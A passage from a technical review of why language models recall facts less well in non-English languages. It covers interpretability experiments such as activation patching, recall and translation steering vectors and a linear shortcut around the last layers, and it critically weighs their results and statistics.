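They also tested individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. For each relation, they found the five heads most important for correct answers in English and switched them off for prompts in other languages. This clearly hurt correct answers, so those answers depend on some of the same heads as the English ones. It made little difference to wrong answers, so the English heads contributed little when the model failed. The test doesn't show why, but the heads may have received a weak signal about the relation, or a subject vector with no useful fact to extract.

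To strengthen the signal, Lu and colleagues made what they call a recall vector. They started from prompts with five solved examples, which are known to help a model identify the task. They averaged the vectors at the last position over a set $D$ of such prompts, covering all the relations and languages, and added the average to the last position of prompts without examples. The best version on their validation data used layer 3 and doubled the average:

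$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} h_n^{(3)}(p), \qquad h_n \leftarrow h_n + 2v$$

The same vector goes into every prompt, whether it asks about the currency of Brazil or the colour of a banana. On the test half of the data, the results were:

| Language of the prompt | Right English answer in the middle layers | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17.9% → 41.8% | 2.4% → 36.3% |
| Japanese | 11.7% → 50.0% | 6.5% → 31.5% |
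| Korean | 19.0% → 43.6% | 10.5% → 29.0% |
| French | 53.6% → 56.4% | 46.4% → 46.0% |
| Spanish | 46.0% → 66.4% | 36.2% → 54.0% |
| All five | 29.3% → 51.6% | 20.1% → 39.4% |
| English | 56.1% → 68.2% | 61.3% → 72.2% |

This is strong evidence that many of the failures were not due to missing facts. A single vector used for all prompts can't contain specific facts such as the currency of Brazil, so the facts it helped to recover must already have been in the weights. The change reduced the share of non-English prompts with no correct English answer in the middle layers from about 71% to about 48%.

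The vector also raised accuracy in English by 11 points, so it does more than repair a problem with other languages. Because of that gain, the gap between English and the other five languages shrank only from 41 points to 33, even though accuracy in those five almost doubled. Accuracy in French didn't improve. This pattern suggests that the vector mainly makes the model give a short answer immediately. If so, it would help most with the Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts, which the model was least likely to continue with an answer.

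Five examples in the prompt worked better than the vector. Lu and colleagues expected this, because examples also show the specific relation and the language of the answer. But examples can also hint at the answer itself. In their sample prompt on religions, the example answers are Islam (twice), Catholic, Buddhism and Shinto, which leaves few other plausible answers for South Korea. The vector is averaged over ten relations, so it contains much less of this kind of hint. That makes it better evidence of recall, even though its effect is smaller.

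Recall and conversion are also hard to repair separately. The researchers designed another vector to improve the translation of an English answer into the prompt's language, but it also raised the share of prompts in which the right English answer appeared in the middle layers, from 29.3% to 33.5%.

### Which steps of English recall carry over

If the same process recalls facts in English and in other languages, a signal taken from an English prompt should work in a prompt in another language. Fierro and colleagues tested this by patching. They copied the vector at the last position of an English prompt into another prompt, at each layer in turn, and looked at how the answer changed. They tested EuroLLM and XGLM, which work like the Llama models, and mT5, which reads the prompt with one set of layers (the encoder) and writes the answer with another (the decoder).

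They used three kinds of prompt pair, each meant to reveal one moment in the process. Here they are with Russian as the other language:

| English prompt that supplies the vector | Prompt that receives it | Revealing answer | What the vector holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is (in English) | Berlin | The relation, but no answer yet |
| France's capital is | Germany's capital is (in Russian) | Berlin, in Latin letters | The output language as well, but no answer yet |
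| France's capital is | The official language of France is (in Russian) | Paris, in Russian | The relation, but not yet the output language |

All three answers occurred. With the last pair, EuroLLM answered the English prompt's question in Russian in 61.7% of cases. With the pair about two capitals, it named the capital of the Russian prompt's country in English in 63.5% of cases, and the capital of the English prompt's country in Russian in only 4.6%. So in EuroLLM and XGLM, the relation reaches the last position first, the output language arrives next, and the model finds the answer only after that. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same time.

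Fierro and colleagues describe the vector at the last position as a function that the model applies to the subject, such as "find the capital and give it in English". A function formed from an English prompt also works on a subject given in Russian. The steps that represent the subject and the relation therefore seem to carry over between languages, while the last step, extracting the answer, depends on the output language.

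One of their results supports the idea that the relation signal is weaker outside English. When the two prompts asked for the same relation, patching the English vector into the middle layers of EuroLLM or XGLM often did little harm. In some languages, it even made the right answer more probable than the prompt's own vector did. This evidence is causal and, unlike the lens measurement by Lu and colleagues, doesn't depend on the relation being readable as an English word.

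But the results varied a lot between languages. For Vietnamese prompts, EuroLLM gave the revealing answer in 16.1% of cases with the pair about two capitals and in only 3.9% (4 of 102) with the pair about France. More importantly, Fierro and colleagues used only correct answers, so the patches show how recall works in Russian when it succeeds. When recall fails, the subject's vector may lack the fact altogether, in which case a better function could not extract it.

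Fierro and colleagues also find that the language is already set when the model extracts the answer, whereas Lu and colleagues think that the model finds the answer in English and then translates it. The difference may come from the models, since Fierro and colleagues studied EuroLLM and XGLM, which were trained on more multilingual text than the Llama models that Lu and colleagues mainly studied. It may also come from the patches, which Fierro and colleagues always took from English prompts. These patches show that an instruction to answer in English arrives before the answer, but they can't show whether an instruction to answer in Russian does too. Qian and Scherrer's results on Gemma-3-4B suggest that the timing could differ between languages, because the choice of English came first in that model and other languages took over later.

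### Absent, unrecognised or poorly cued

A recall failure can mean that the model never learned the fact, that it doesn't connect the name in the question with what it knows, or that the prompt doesn't make clear enough what to retrieve. The prompting tests can partly separate these causes if one applies them to the same question:

| Change to a failed question | If the fact is absent | If the name is unrecognised | If the task is poorly cued |
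|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it in English | Still wrong | Right | Usually right |
| Add the English name | Still wrong | Right | Little change |
| Add examples about other subjects, in the same language | Still wrong | Little change | Right |

Llama-3.2-3B comes closest to having had all three tests, though on different sets of facts. Solved examples seem to make the largest difference, so poor cueing probably explains more of this model's errors on bare prompts than unrecognised names do. With three examples in the prompt, the model still got 35% of the KLAR questions wrong, and adding the English name reduced that by 7 points. The remaining errors could come from absent facts, names that even the English form doesn't help with, or conversion failures.

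Training, like hints in the prompt, can show that a model already knows facts it fails to recall. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained two models on about 56,000 facts in 12 languages, then tested them on KLAR items that didn't overlap with the training facts. One training method, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers in each language and adds a bonus when all 12 are correct. It raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 47.7% to 57.1% in the KLAR languages used in training, and from 35.8% to 44.0% in ten others. The training didn't supply the tested facts, so the model must have known many of them already.

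The model probably learned more than how to format its answers, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, which should teach the format just as well, added only 2.8 and 4.1 points. Von Rad and colleagues measured only the final result, so the gain in free-form answers could come from better recall or better conversion. The best method also depended on the model. For OLMo-2-7B, which learned mostly from English, training the model to follow its English answers when responding in other languages worked best and added 11.8 points.

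Some evidence also suggests that many facts really are absent, at least from what the model learned in a given language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares how often facts occur in a model's training text with how well the model recalls them in each language. More frequent facts were more likely to be recalled in every language examined. In Russian, recall was almost perfect for facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. If the model transferred facts freely between languages, a fact's frequency in Russian should matter less, because English text could make up for it. But facts that are frequent in Russian are probably frequent in English too, so the pattern doesn't prove that the model learned them from Russian.

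The prompting tests in the table can't always distinguish a fact that is absent in one language from a name the model fails to recognise. A model might have stored the capital of Canada only in connection with the English name, yet still recognise the Chinese name, 加拿大, and correctly name the country's continent. Asking in English or adding "Canada" to the prompt would produce the right answer in either case. Comparing several facts about the same subject would help, because if the model answers other questions about 加拿大 correctly in Chinese, failure to recognise the name can't be the whole problem.

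Controlling the training text separates the two cases more clearly. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* does this for 500 facts, using an English model with 572 million parameters that is trained further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. One version of the Persian text never mentions the subjects of the facts. Another includes neutral sentences that contain each subject's Persian name but none of the facts about it. A model trained on the second version has seen the names in Persian but can know the facts only from English.

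In the paper's main result, most facts failed to transfer when the model's training text never included the subjects' names in Persian. Some of that failure could be due to the names, which share no letters with their English forms. If the model trained on the neutral sentences recalls more facts than the model trained without the names, an unfamiliar name was part of the obstacle. If it recalls no more, exposure to the name isn't enough, and the model would need text that connects the Persian name with the facts it learned in English.

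Two further controls guard against simpler explanations. The first removes a similar amount of text at random but keeps every sentence about the subjects and objects, to test whether losing text does harm by itself. The second uses wrong options that are close to the right one, such as other large Iranian cities for the birthplace of someone with an Iranian name. With random options, the model could often guess the right city from the sound of the name, and the guess would look like a fact recalled from English.

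## Failures in turning the answer into the language of the question

After the right answer forms in the middle layers, the model still has to express it in the query language. LLaMA2 seems to fail at this step on the Canada question, since "Ottawa" can be read partway through the layers but the model outputs "Toronto".

### What the late layers do

At the last position, the late layers start from a vector that holds the answer and some information about the output language, and they can still use attention to draw on the rest of the question. They have to turn this vector into one that gives the highest score to the first token of "渥太华". If the name has several tokens, the model repeats the process for each remaining token, adding the tokens it has already written to the prompt.

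Lu and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of Llama-3.2-3B do this work. They damaged the input, restored one component at a time to its state in the undamaged run, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{undamaged}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}$$

In layers 22 to 25, restoring an MLP brought back 9.82% on average, compared with 2.74% for an attention component. The 2.74% seems to be for a single attention head, which would make the comparison favour the MLPs, because each layer has one MLP but many heads.

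Several experiments give a layer at which the late step begins:

| Model | Layers in total | Late step begins | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 28 | English answer starts to fall under the logit lens |
| BLOOM-560M | 24 | 19 | English answer starts to fall under the logit lens |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | about 22 | Logit lens and patching of MLPs |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 24 | Patching switches the output language |
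| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 24 | Patching switches the output language |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 28 | Patching switches the output language |

The last three rows come from Qian and Scherrer, who repeated their Gemma experiment on two other models. All three models first defaulted to English, then determined the content, and selected a particular non-English language 7 to 10 layers later. A model could therefore have the right content for several layers before it selects Chinese, which makes an error like the one about Canada possible. But the tasks were translation and reading comprehension, so the prompt already contained the content and the models didn't have to recall it.

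The output language also doesn't depend only on the last position. When Qian and Scherrer patched in a vector from a prompt that asked for English, 68 to 94% of Gemma's outputs switched to English. With vectors from prompts that asked for other languages, at most 44% switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Yet about 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into interpretable parts much as a transcoder does, accounted for over 90% of the difference in the vector between two closely related languages. Changing the features for these languages at the last position hardly ever changed the output language. The model may get the language from other positions, which a patch at the last position doesn't change.

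### The capital of West Germany

Wang and colleagues traced individual wrong answers through LLaMA2 layer by layer. In one example, they asked 西德的首都在哪里? 答案是: ("What was the capital of West Germany? The answer is:"). The right answer is Bonn, or 波恩 in Chinese. They tracked how the lens ranked the right answer in English, the right answer in Chinese and the wrong answer that the model finally gave.

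On average across all the KLAR questions, the right answer begins to climb at about layer 12. In the middle and upper layers, the English answer often ranks first, so the model seems to have recalled Bonn. The right Chinese name should take over from about layer 28, but the wrong one rises past it and ranks first at the end.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged over LLaMA2's errors in all its languages. The right answer rose in rank through the middle layers, both in English and in the query language, much as it does when the model answers correctly. The wrong answer overtook it only in the last layers. They conclude that the model usually recalls the fact and then fails to convert it into the query language.

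But they didn't track the wrong answer in English. Suppose the wrong answer was Berlin, the obvious rival to Bonn. If "Berlin" ranked just behind "Bonn" in the middle layers, the model was nearly undecided before conversion began, and a small disturbance could have reversed the order. If "Berlin" ranked 5,000th, the late layers must have introduced the error. The three published ranks are consistent with either explanation.

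Many of the other examples also have a plausible wrong answer. The Spanish question is about the capital of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, where Amsterdam is easily confused with The Hague, the seat of government. The Dutch question is about the capital of Vichy France, where Paris is an easy mistake. All 11 published examples are about capitals, and Wang and colleagues chose them because they show the pattern, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

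### A linear shortcut around the last layers

If the last layers spoil a good answer, replacing them with something simpler might help. Wang and colleagues tried this with a linear map. Let $F$ be the function that the layers after layer $n$ compute, which turns the vector $h_n$ into the final vector $h_N$. Near any one example, a linear function approximates $F$, with the Jacobian $\partial F/\partial h_n$ (the matrix of its derivatives) as the slope. They averaged the slopes and offsets over questions that the model had answered correctly:

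$$W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_n}\right], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[h_N - \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_n}h_n\right], \qquad f(h_n) = \beta W h_n + b$$

Each language has its own $W$ and $b$, which are the same for every relation. The factor $\beta$ is needed because the average slope tends to understate how much the final vector changes. The model rescales vectors inside each layer, so a larger input doesn't produce a proportionally larger output. In LLaMA2, the best $\beta$ ranged from 1 for Vietnamese to 4.75 for Catalan.

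To answer a question, the model runs normally up to layer $n$, applies $f$, and passes the result straight to the output matrix. The best $n$ was 30 of 32 layers for LLaMA2 and 21 of 24 for BLOOM. The shortcut replaces only the last two layers of LLaMA2, but the change from English to the query language starts well before layer 30.

The table gives the accuracy for English and the average for the other 11 languages tested in LLaMA2 and the other six in BLOOM:

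| | LLaMA2 | LLaMA2 with shortcut | BLOOM | BLOOM with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 71.47% | 76.08% | 43.24% | 51.67% |
| English | 81.41% | 85.06% | 46.81% | 58.24% |
| Other languages | 70.57% | 75.26% | 42.65% | 50.58% |
| Gap in points | 10.84 | 9.80 | 4.16 | 7.66 |

Accuracy rose in every language, and consistency rose from 70.44% to 75.52% in LLaMA2 and from 54.16% to 60.32% in BLOOM. In LLaMA2, the gains were largest for Chinese (7.5 points) and Japanese (7.4 points), which suggests that the shortcut repairs some conversion failures.

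The shortcut clearly does more than help convert answers into the language of the question, because English improved too. LLaMA2's middle layers already favour English words, so English answers need little conversion, yet the shortcut removed about 20% of the errors in English and 16% of those in the other languages. As a result, it narrowed the gap by only one point in LLaMA2 and widened it in BLOOM. One possible reason English improved is the factor $\beta$. The offset $b$ is the same for every question in a language, so a $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to what is specific to the question. That could help the model pick an answer in any language, including English.

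Wang and colleagues almost certainly scored the shortcut on facts they had also used to fit it. They fitted it on 25 correctly answered facts per relation, up to 500 in each language, and then scored it on all 2,619. For some relations, there can't have been many correct answers left over after fitting. LLaMA2, for example, gets only 36% of the 46 questions about occupations right on average, or about 17.

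This overlap is a limited problem because the model had already answered the fitted facts correctly, so they can't add new correct answers. They can only make the shortcut look safer than it is, by staying right when other facts might have turned wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 25 facts per relation in each language, again scoring the models on the full set. LLaMA2's accuracy rose only to 72.26%, and BLOOM's fell to 31.73%. Including some training facts in the test is therefore not enough to produce a large gain.

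I am more concerned about how they chose the settings. For each language, they searched 21 values of $\beta$, together with different layers and sample sizes, for the combination with the highest accuracy. They don't mention using a separate set of facts for this search. Picking the best of so many settings on the facts used for scoring will overstate the gain somewhat, and we can't tell from the paper by how much.

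### Why reading out the middle and translating it fails

Wang and colleagues also tried reading the English answer directly from the vector and translating it. They took the lens's top token at layer 30 of LLaMA2 and put it through Google Translate. The result was the right answer only 13.93% of the time.

At first sight, this is bad news for the claim that the model has already found the answer. But the method also failed where no translation was needed:

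| Language | Normal answer | Top token at layer 30, translated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.41% | 43.05% |
| Spanish | 78.44% | 28.42% |
| Dutch | 77.22% | 15.24% |
| Russian | 67.02% | 2.72% |
| Chinese | 53.88% | 1.67% |
| Japanese | 63.05% | 0.13% |

Reading out the token lost almost half of the correct answers in English, probably mainly because the vector at the last position predicts only the next token. That token is often only a piece of a name, and Google Translate can't recover a city from its first syllable. The choice of layer makes this worse for other languages. By layer 30, the English answer has been falling for two layers, so the top token for a Chinese question may already be a fragment of a Chinese word, or even a single byte of a character.

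The 13.93% therefore mostly results from reading single tokens at a late layer. A better test would read at the layer where the English answer is strongest and reconstruct the whole word before translating it.

Translating the whole question into English and the model's answer back avoids the problem of fragments, but accuracy averaged only about 54%, well below the 71% for asking directly. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to the translation of names. In Chinese, LLaMA2's weakest language, the method instead raised accuracy from 53.88% to 60.38%, nearly as much as the shortcut did. The outside translator evidently reduced accuracy in Chinese less than the model's own processing did.

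### Translating a word on request

Lu and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.2-3B can translate the answers to their factual prompts by asking for each translation directly, as in "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:". The model got 56.1% right, compared with 21.3% for the factual prompts.

A factual prompt requires the model to recall the answer as well as convert it, so these two figures aren't a fair comparison. Of the 792 prompts for which the right English answer ranked first at layer 21, the model answered 385 correctly (49%). Counting only these prompts, the shortfall against translation on request is about 7 points instead of 35. The two sets of words also differ, since the model probably recalls common words more often, and those are easier to translate.

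Still, the model handles the two tasks somewhat differently. In both, the English word reaches the last position by about layer 17, and the MLPs in layers 22 to 27 do most of the converting. But when Lu and colleagues compared which neurons in those MLPs were active, the cosine similarity between the tasks averaged only 0.5.

They reasoned that a translation prompt must leave some signal in the residual stream that a factual prompt lacks. To isolate it, they averaged the vectors at the last position over all translation prompts $T$ and over all factual prompts $C$, and took the difference:

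$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{p \in T} h_p^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} h_p^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \Delta^{(\ell)}$$

The averages cover all the relations and languages, so the vector can't contain the answer to any particular question. Similarly, when Qian and Scherrer switched the output language to English, adding the difference between two average vectors worked about as well as a vector from the matching sentence.

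Among prompts with the right English answer in the middle layers, adding the translation vector at layer 21 raised the share with the right final answer from 39.56% to 67.74%, averaged over the five languages. (The first figure is below the 49% above because it gives each language equal weight and comes from the test half of the data.) Chinese accounts for almost half of the improvement, with its rate rising from 0% to 67%. The 0% is based on about 45 Chinese test prompts for which the right English answer ranked first in the middle layers.

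A rate of exactly zero looks more like a failure to give an answer at that point in the sentence than a poor vocabulary. The translation prompts ask for a single word and end with a colon, so their average vector probably carries a signal to produce a word immediately. Lu and colleagues report something similar for the middle layers, where the top token was often nonsense such as "WHAT" before the change and a proper answer such as "mammals" afterwards.

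The results for the recall vector, which they had built from prompts with solved examples to strengthen recall, support this reading:

| Vector added | Right English answer in the middle | Right final answer, given the right English one | Right final answer | Right final answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 39.6% | 20.1% | 61.3% |
| Translation | 33.5% | 67.7% | 31.5% | 58.9% |
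| Recall | 51.6% | 61.1% | 39.4% | 72.2% |
| Both | 54.9% | 61.3% | 41.2% | 63.7% |

(The first three columns of figures are for the five other languages.)

The recall vector improved conversion almost as much as the vector designed for that purpose. This makes sense if both vectors push the model to answer immediately in the language of the prompt. The result also means we can't take the rise from 39.56% to 67.74% as the effect of better translation alone.

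Lu and colleagues report that using the recall and translation vectors together raised accuracy by 19.04 points on average and by 37.6 points in Chinese, the weakest language. Their tables by language show slightly larger gains of 21.15 and 39.44 points. Most of the gain comes from the recall vector, and adding the translation vector raised accuracy by less than 2 more points. Together, the vectors narrowed the gap between English and the other languages from 41 points to about 22, while the recall vector alone narrowed it to 33. Much of the extra narrowing occurred because English lost most of its gain from the recall vector.

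Writing the translation out did worse than working inside the model, as in Wang and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B translate the prompt into English, answer it and translate the answer back, in three steps. One Chinese prompt was about the language in which the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* was written. The model's English translation was about the cathedral instead, so the model answered "Latin" and translated that correctly into Chinese. A small model can evidently introduce more errors by translating a question than it avoids. Fine-tuning on the facts did better overall than the vectors, which came close for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

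### Do correct answers pass through English?

The idea that models convert answers from English assumes that the English answer forms first. Lu and colleagues' counts allow a rough check. Among the correct answers, the right English answer did not rank first in 24% of cases at layer 21 and 20% at layer 22. An answer that never appears in English would be among these cases at both layers, so at most 20% of the correct answers formed without readable English at any layer. The true share could be much smaller, because the English word may have ranked first at another layer or ranked second.

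The check is less reassuring for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Most of the correct answers are in French and Spanish, which share many words with English, such as "piano", and the lens can't assign these words to one language. From the percentages for the test half, I calculate that the model got about 48 prompts right in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. About 19 of these (40%, though the numbers are very small) had no English answer on top, including all six of the correct Chinese answers.

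Most correct answers probably pass through an intermediate representation that decodes as English, but a considerable share of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean may not. If a model can reach a Chinese answer without a readable English one, a missing English answer doesn't prove that recall failed, so it isn't enough to count the error as a recall failure.

### Is this the main cause of the gap?

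Wang and colleagues call conversion the main point of failure. In the count by Lu and colleagues, it accounts for only 21.7% of errors. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the two papers studied different errors in different ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA2-7B, BLOOM-560M | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Prompts | Questions ending in "The answer is:" | Unfinished sentences |
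| Accuracy in English | 81% (LLaMA2) | 61% |
| Errors they set out to explain | Those on facts the model gets right in English | All errors |
| Scoring | Whole answer | Next token |
| Evidence | Average rank of the answer | Number of prompts with the answer on top |

The share of errors that are conversion failures depends heavily on which errors are counted. By the calculation in the previous section, leaving out the facts that the model also misses in English raises this share in Lu and colleagues' data to as much as 43%. The share also depends on the layer at which one reads the English answer, ranging from 12% of all errors at layer 20 to 51% at layer 26.

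The prompts should also increase the share of errors that come from conversion. A question that ends in "The answer is:" makes the task clear, so recall should fail less often.

Average ranks probably make conversion look more important than it is. Suppose a model makes ten errors. The right English answer ranks 1st in the middle layers in five of them and 200th in the other five, so the average rank is about 100. On a scale that runs to 32,000, this looks like successful recall, but by Lu and colleagues' standard, half of the errors are recall failures. The averaged curves show that right answers become much more prominent even when the model ends up wrong, but not how many of those answers ranked 1st.

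The repairs don't establish what share of the errors are conversion failures either. Wang and colleagues' shortcut removed about 16% of LLaMA2's errors. If conversion failures are the majority, the shortcut left most of them uncorrected, which is possible because a linear map over two layers is crude. But 16% isn't a minimum for their share, because some of the errors it removed were in English. Lu and colleagues' translation vector removed about 14% of the errors in their five languages, partly by improving recall.

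I conclude that conversion failures are common, but neither paper shows that they are the main cause. They probably account for a larger share of the misses in LLaMA2 with clear questions than in Llama-3.2-3B with unfinished sentences. Counting these failures question by question in LLaMA2, across every middle layer and only for facts it gets right in English, would measure their share much better than the average ranks or a comparison between papers.

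### Predicting which facts will fail

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which facts a model can convert into Japanese, without showing it the Japanese question. (The team overlaps with that of *Paths Not Taken*.) They propose that a model has to combine a fact with a language, and that this goes wrong when the two occupy similar directions in the residual stream. In a simplified picture, a vector is the sum of a part for the content and a part for the language. Later layers can separate the parts easily if they are at right angles, but this gets harder the more they overlap.

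For the fact, they took the vector at the last position of the English question and subtracted the average over similar prompts, since the prompt's format would otherwise dominate the result. For the language, they ran 1,200 stretches of ordinary web text through the model and found the directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that cover 99% of the variation in its vectors. These directions are at right angles to one another. Their interference score for a fact with vector $a$ then reduces to the average overlap

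$$\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\cos(a, b_j)\right|$$

They tested the score on KLAR with Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, using facts that each model got right in English. Within each language, the models were more likely to miss facts with higher scores. The score identified errors better than the language's overall failure rate did in every case except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen was trained on a lot of Chinese, and the researchers suggest that it may represent some facts directly in Chinese, without combining an English-like fact with a language. This would fit the correct answers in *Paths Not Taken* that showed no readable English.

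The result suggests that part of the gap depends on the individual fact and not only on how well the model knows the language. But it doesn't identify which stage fails, because the method doesn't examine the model's internal states when it runs in the other language. Overlap could disturb recall as well as conversion. Overlap and failure could also have a common cause. A fact that the model only just gets right in English may have a less distinctive vector, which overlaps with everything, and may also be the first to fail in any other language. If interference with a particular language is the cause, a fact's overlap with Japanese should predict failures in Japanese better than its overlap with Spanish does.

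### When both answers are acceptable

A model's answers can differ between languages without any failure to convert the right answer, because some questions have several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) repeatedly asked four models the same questions of this kind in six languages and compared how often each answer came up. The answers differed most between languages for occupations and cities of origin, and least for more clear-cut facts such as capitals.

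He then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions the way it answers them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Wang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues attempted the reverse. He measured how well the answers matched, not whether they were correct. He tried three methods: telling the model to take the perspective of a person from the relevant group, adding a steering vector built from pairs of answers that the model preferred in English and in the other language, and training small additions to the model's weights.

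Each method brought the English answers closer to those in the other language in at least 8 of 9 comparisons. The simple instruction did best overall. The steering vectors were sensitive to the choice of layer and strength, and they could disturb answers that needed no correction. In one test, the Bulgarian vector worsened the answers for 182 ordinary subjects and improved them for only 36.

Manev concludes that inconsistency is partly a problem of selection, because the model has several answers available and the language of the question affects which one it gives. An instruction in English brought out many of the answers it normally gives in Bulgarian, so those answers weren't tied to Bulgarian wording. Under the logit lens, such a case could easily be mistaken for a conversion failure, since one answer could rank first in English in the middle layers and a different one at the end. Distinguishing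 the two requires checking the rank of both answers in both languages, or sampling repeatedly to see how consistently the model gives one of them.

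## Whether the answers are wrong or only less certain

Asking a model the same question many times can show whether it consistently gives one wrong answer or varies between several answers. Most studies of recall and conversion use only one answer per question, so they can't distinguish the two. Piratla and colleagues asked repeatedly and think the gap between languages comes mostly from variation. On their account, the model's answers in another language scatter around the answer it gives in the source language, rather than centering on a different one.

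Piratla and colleagues' main example is a question from the Hindi part of ECLeKTic, the test built from topics with an article in only one language's Wikipedia. It asks when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was founded (1992). Gemini 2.5 Flash answers correctly and with high confidence in Hindi, but is often wrong in Hebrew. If the model didn't recognise the name in Hebrew, or couldn't retrieve the fact from it, they would expect guesses anywhere between 1500 BC and 2024. They collected a hundred answers, and those in other languages varied a lot but averaged close to 1992.

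That range of guesses is too wide. A model that had never come across Kreeda Bharti could still tell from the name that it was probably a modern Indian organisation, and so might well guess a date in the 1980s or 1990s. Asking about an invented organisation with a similar name would show how much of the clustering comes from sensible guessing.

### Two kinds of error

Piratla and colleagues treat each possible answer $y$ as having a score $z_y$, which a confidence factor $\alpha$ multiplies before the softmax:

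$$P_{\text{source}}(y) = \frac{e^{\alpha_s z_y}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_s z_k}}, \qquad P_{\text{query}}(y) = \frac{e^{\alpha_q w_y}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_q w_k}}$$

For a share $\pi$ of the questions, the scores $w$ in the query language are the same as the source-language scores $z$, and only the confidence factor differs. Errors on these questions are called unbiased, which means that the top-scoring answer is the same as in the source language, whether or not it is correct. For the remaining questions, $w$ is a different set of scores with a different top-scoring answer, and the errors are called biased.

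Take three possible answers for Kreeda Bharti, with made-up probabilities, and halve the confidence factor in Hebrew:

| Answer | Hindi | Hebrew, unbiased | Hebrew, biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 83% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 1986 | 13% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 2000 | 3% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A single Hindi answer and a single Hebrew answer agree 56% of the time in the unbiased case and 30% in the biased case. Taking the most common of ten answers in each language, with ties broken at random, raises agreement to 89% in the unbiased case and lowers it to 9% in the biased case.

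A vote over many answers nearly always picks the model's most likely answer. If that answer is the same in both languages, voting makes them agree more often by removing stray answers. If it differs, any agreement before the vote was by chance, and voting makes them agree less often.

The model also implies that confidence carries over. If the favourite has probability $p_s$ in the source language, there are $m$ possible answers and $\gamma = \alpha_q/\alpha_s$ is at most 1, then in the unbiased case its probability in the query language is

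$$p_q \ge \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)^{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1-p_s}{p_s}\right)^{\gamma}}$$

In the example, raising the model's confidence in Hindi from 83% to 99% would guarantee at least 88% in Hebrew. Piratla and colleagues found that the languages agreed more often on questions where the model was more confident in the source language. But a fact that appears often in the training data is also more likely to appear in several languages, so this pattern would occur under other explanations too.

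### Ten answers to each question

They ran the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, with ten answers per question. ECLeKTic's answers are free text, so a separate model turned each one into an embedding, a vector meant to be similar for texts with similar meanings in any language. For each question, they measured the distance between the average embedding of the source-language answers and the average embedding of the answers from all 11 other languages together. They compared it with the typical distance between answers that their marking model had judged correct, which isn't zero because the wording varies. For about 90% of the questions, the measured distance was within the margin of error of that typical distance, so they put $\pi$ at about 0.9.

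The second dataset was a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in which each question and its four options appear in a mixture of languages. Comparing how often the model chose each option in the mixed and original versions gave an estimate for $\pi$ of about 0.95.

Setting the temperature to zero is a simpler way to remove the scatter, but the resulting answer can be further from the truth than the average at the default setting. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. When Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about Kreeda Bharti at temperature zero, it answered 1986 every time, whereas its answers at the default setting averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. When asked what year Lake Fucino was declared drained (1878), it answered 1870 every time at zero and averaged 1875 at the default.

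Setting the temperature to zero can give a different answer from voting because temperature affects the choice of each token, while voting compares whole answers. Suppose a model answers 1992 on 40% of its attempts, 1986 on 31% and 1985 on 29%, and writes the first three digits as one token. At temperature zero it picks "198", which has a combined probability of 60%, and then completes it as 1986. Voting across many attempts selects 1992. Models that think before answering make thousands of such token choices, so always taking the most likely token can lead to a conclusion they would rarely reach otherwise.

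An average of 1991.7 doesn't show that 1992 was the most common answer. The formal model treats years as separate categories, in which 1991 is as wrong as 1500, so the most common answer matters rather than the mean.

### What the 90% includes

A value of 0.9 for $\pi$ is a share of questions, not the share of the gap that uncertainty causes. Biased errors on the other 10% of questions could lower a model's accuracy by up to 10 points. The gap on ECLeKTic is 6 points for GPT-5 and about 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so even if the estimate is exactly right, biased errors could account for most or all of the gap in these models.

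The estimate also includes many questions that the model can't answer in any language. DeepSeek-R1 gets only 44% right in the source language. When a model is guessing in both Hindi and Hebrew, its guesses may well have similar averages, but that doesn't show whether a fact it knows in Hindi is available in Hebrew. It would be more useful to estimate $\pi$ only on questions that the model reliably gets right in the source language.

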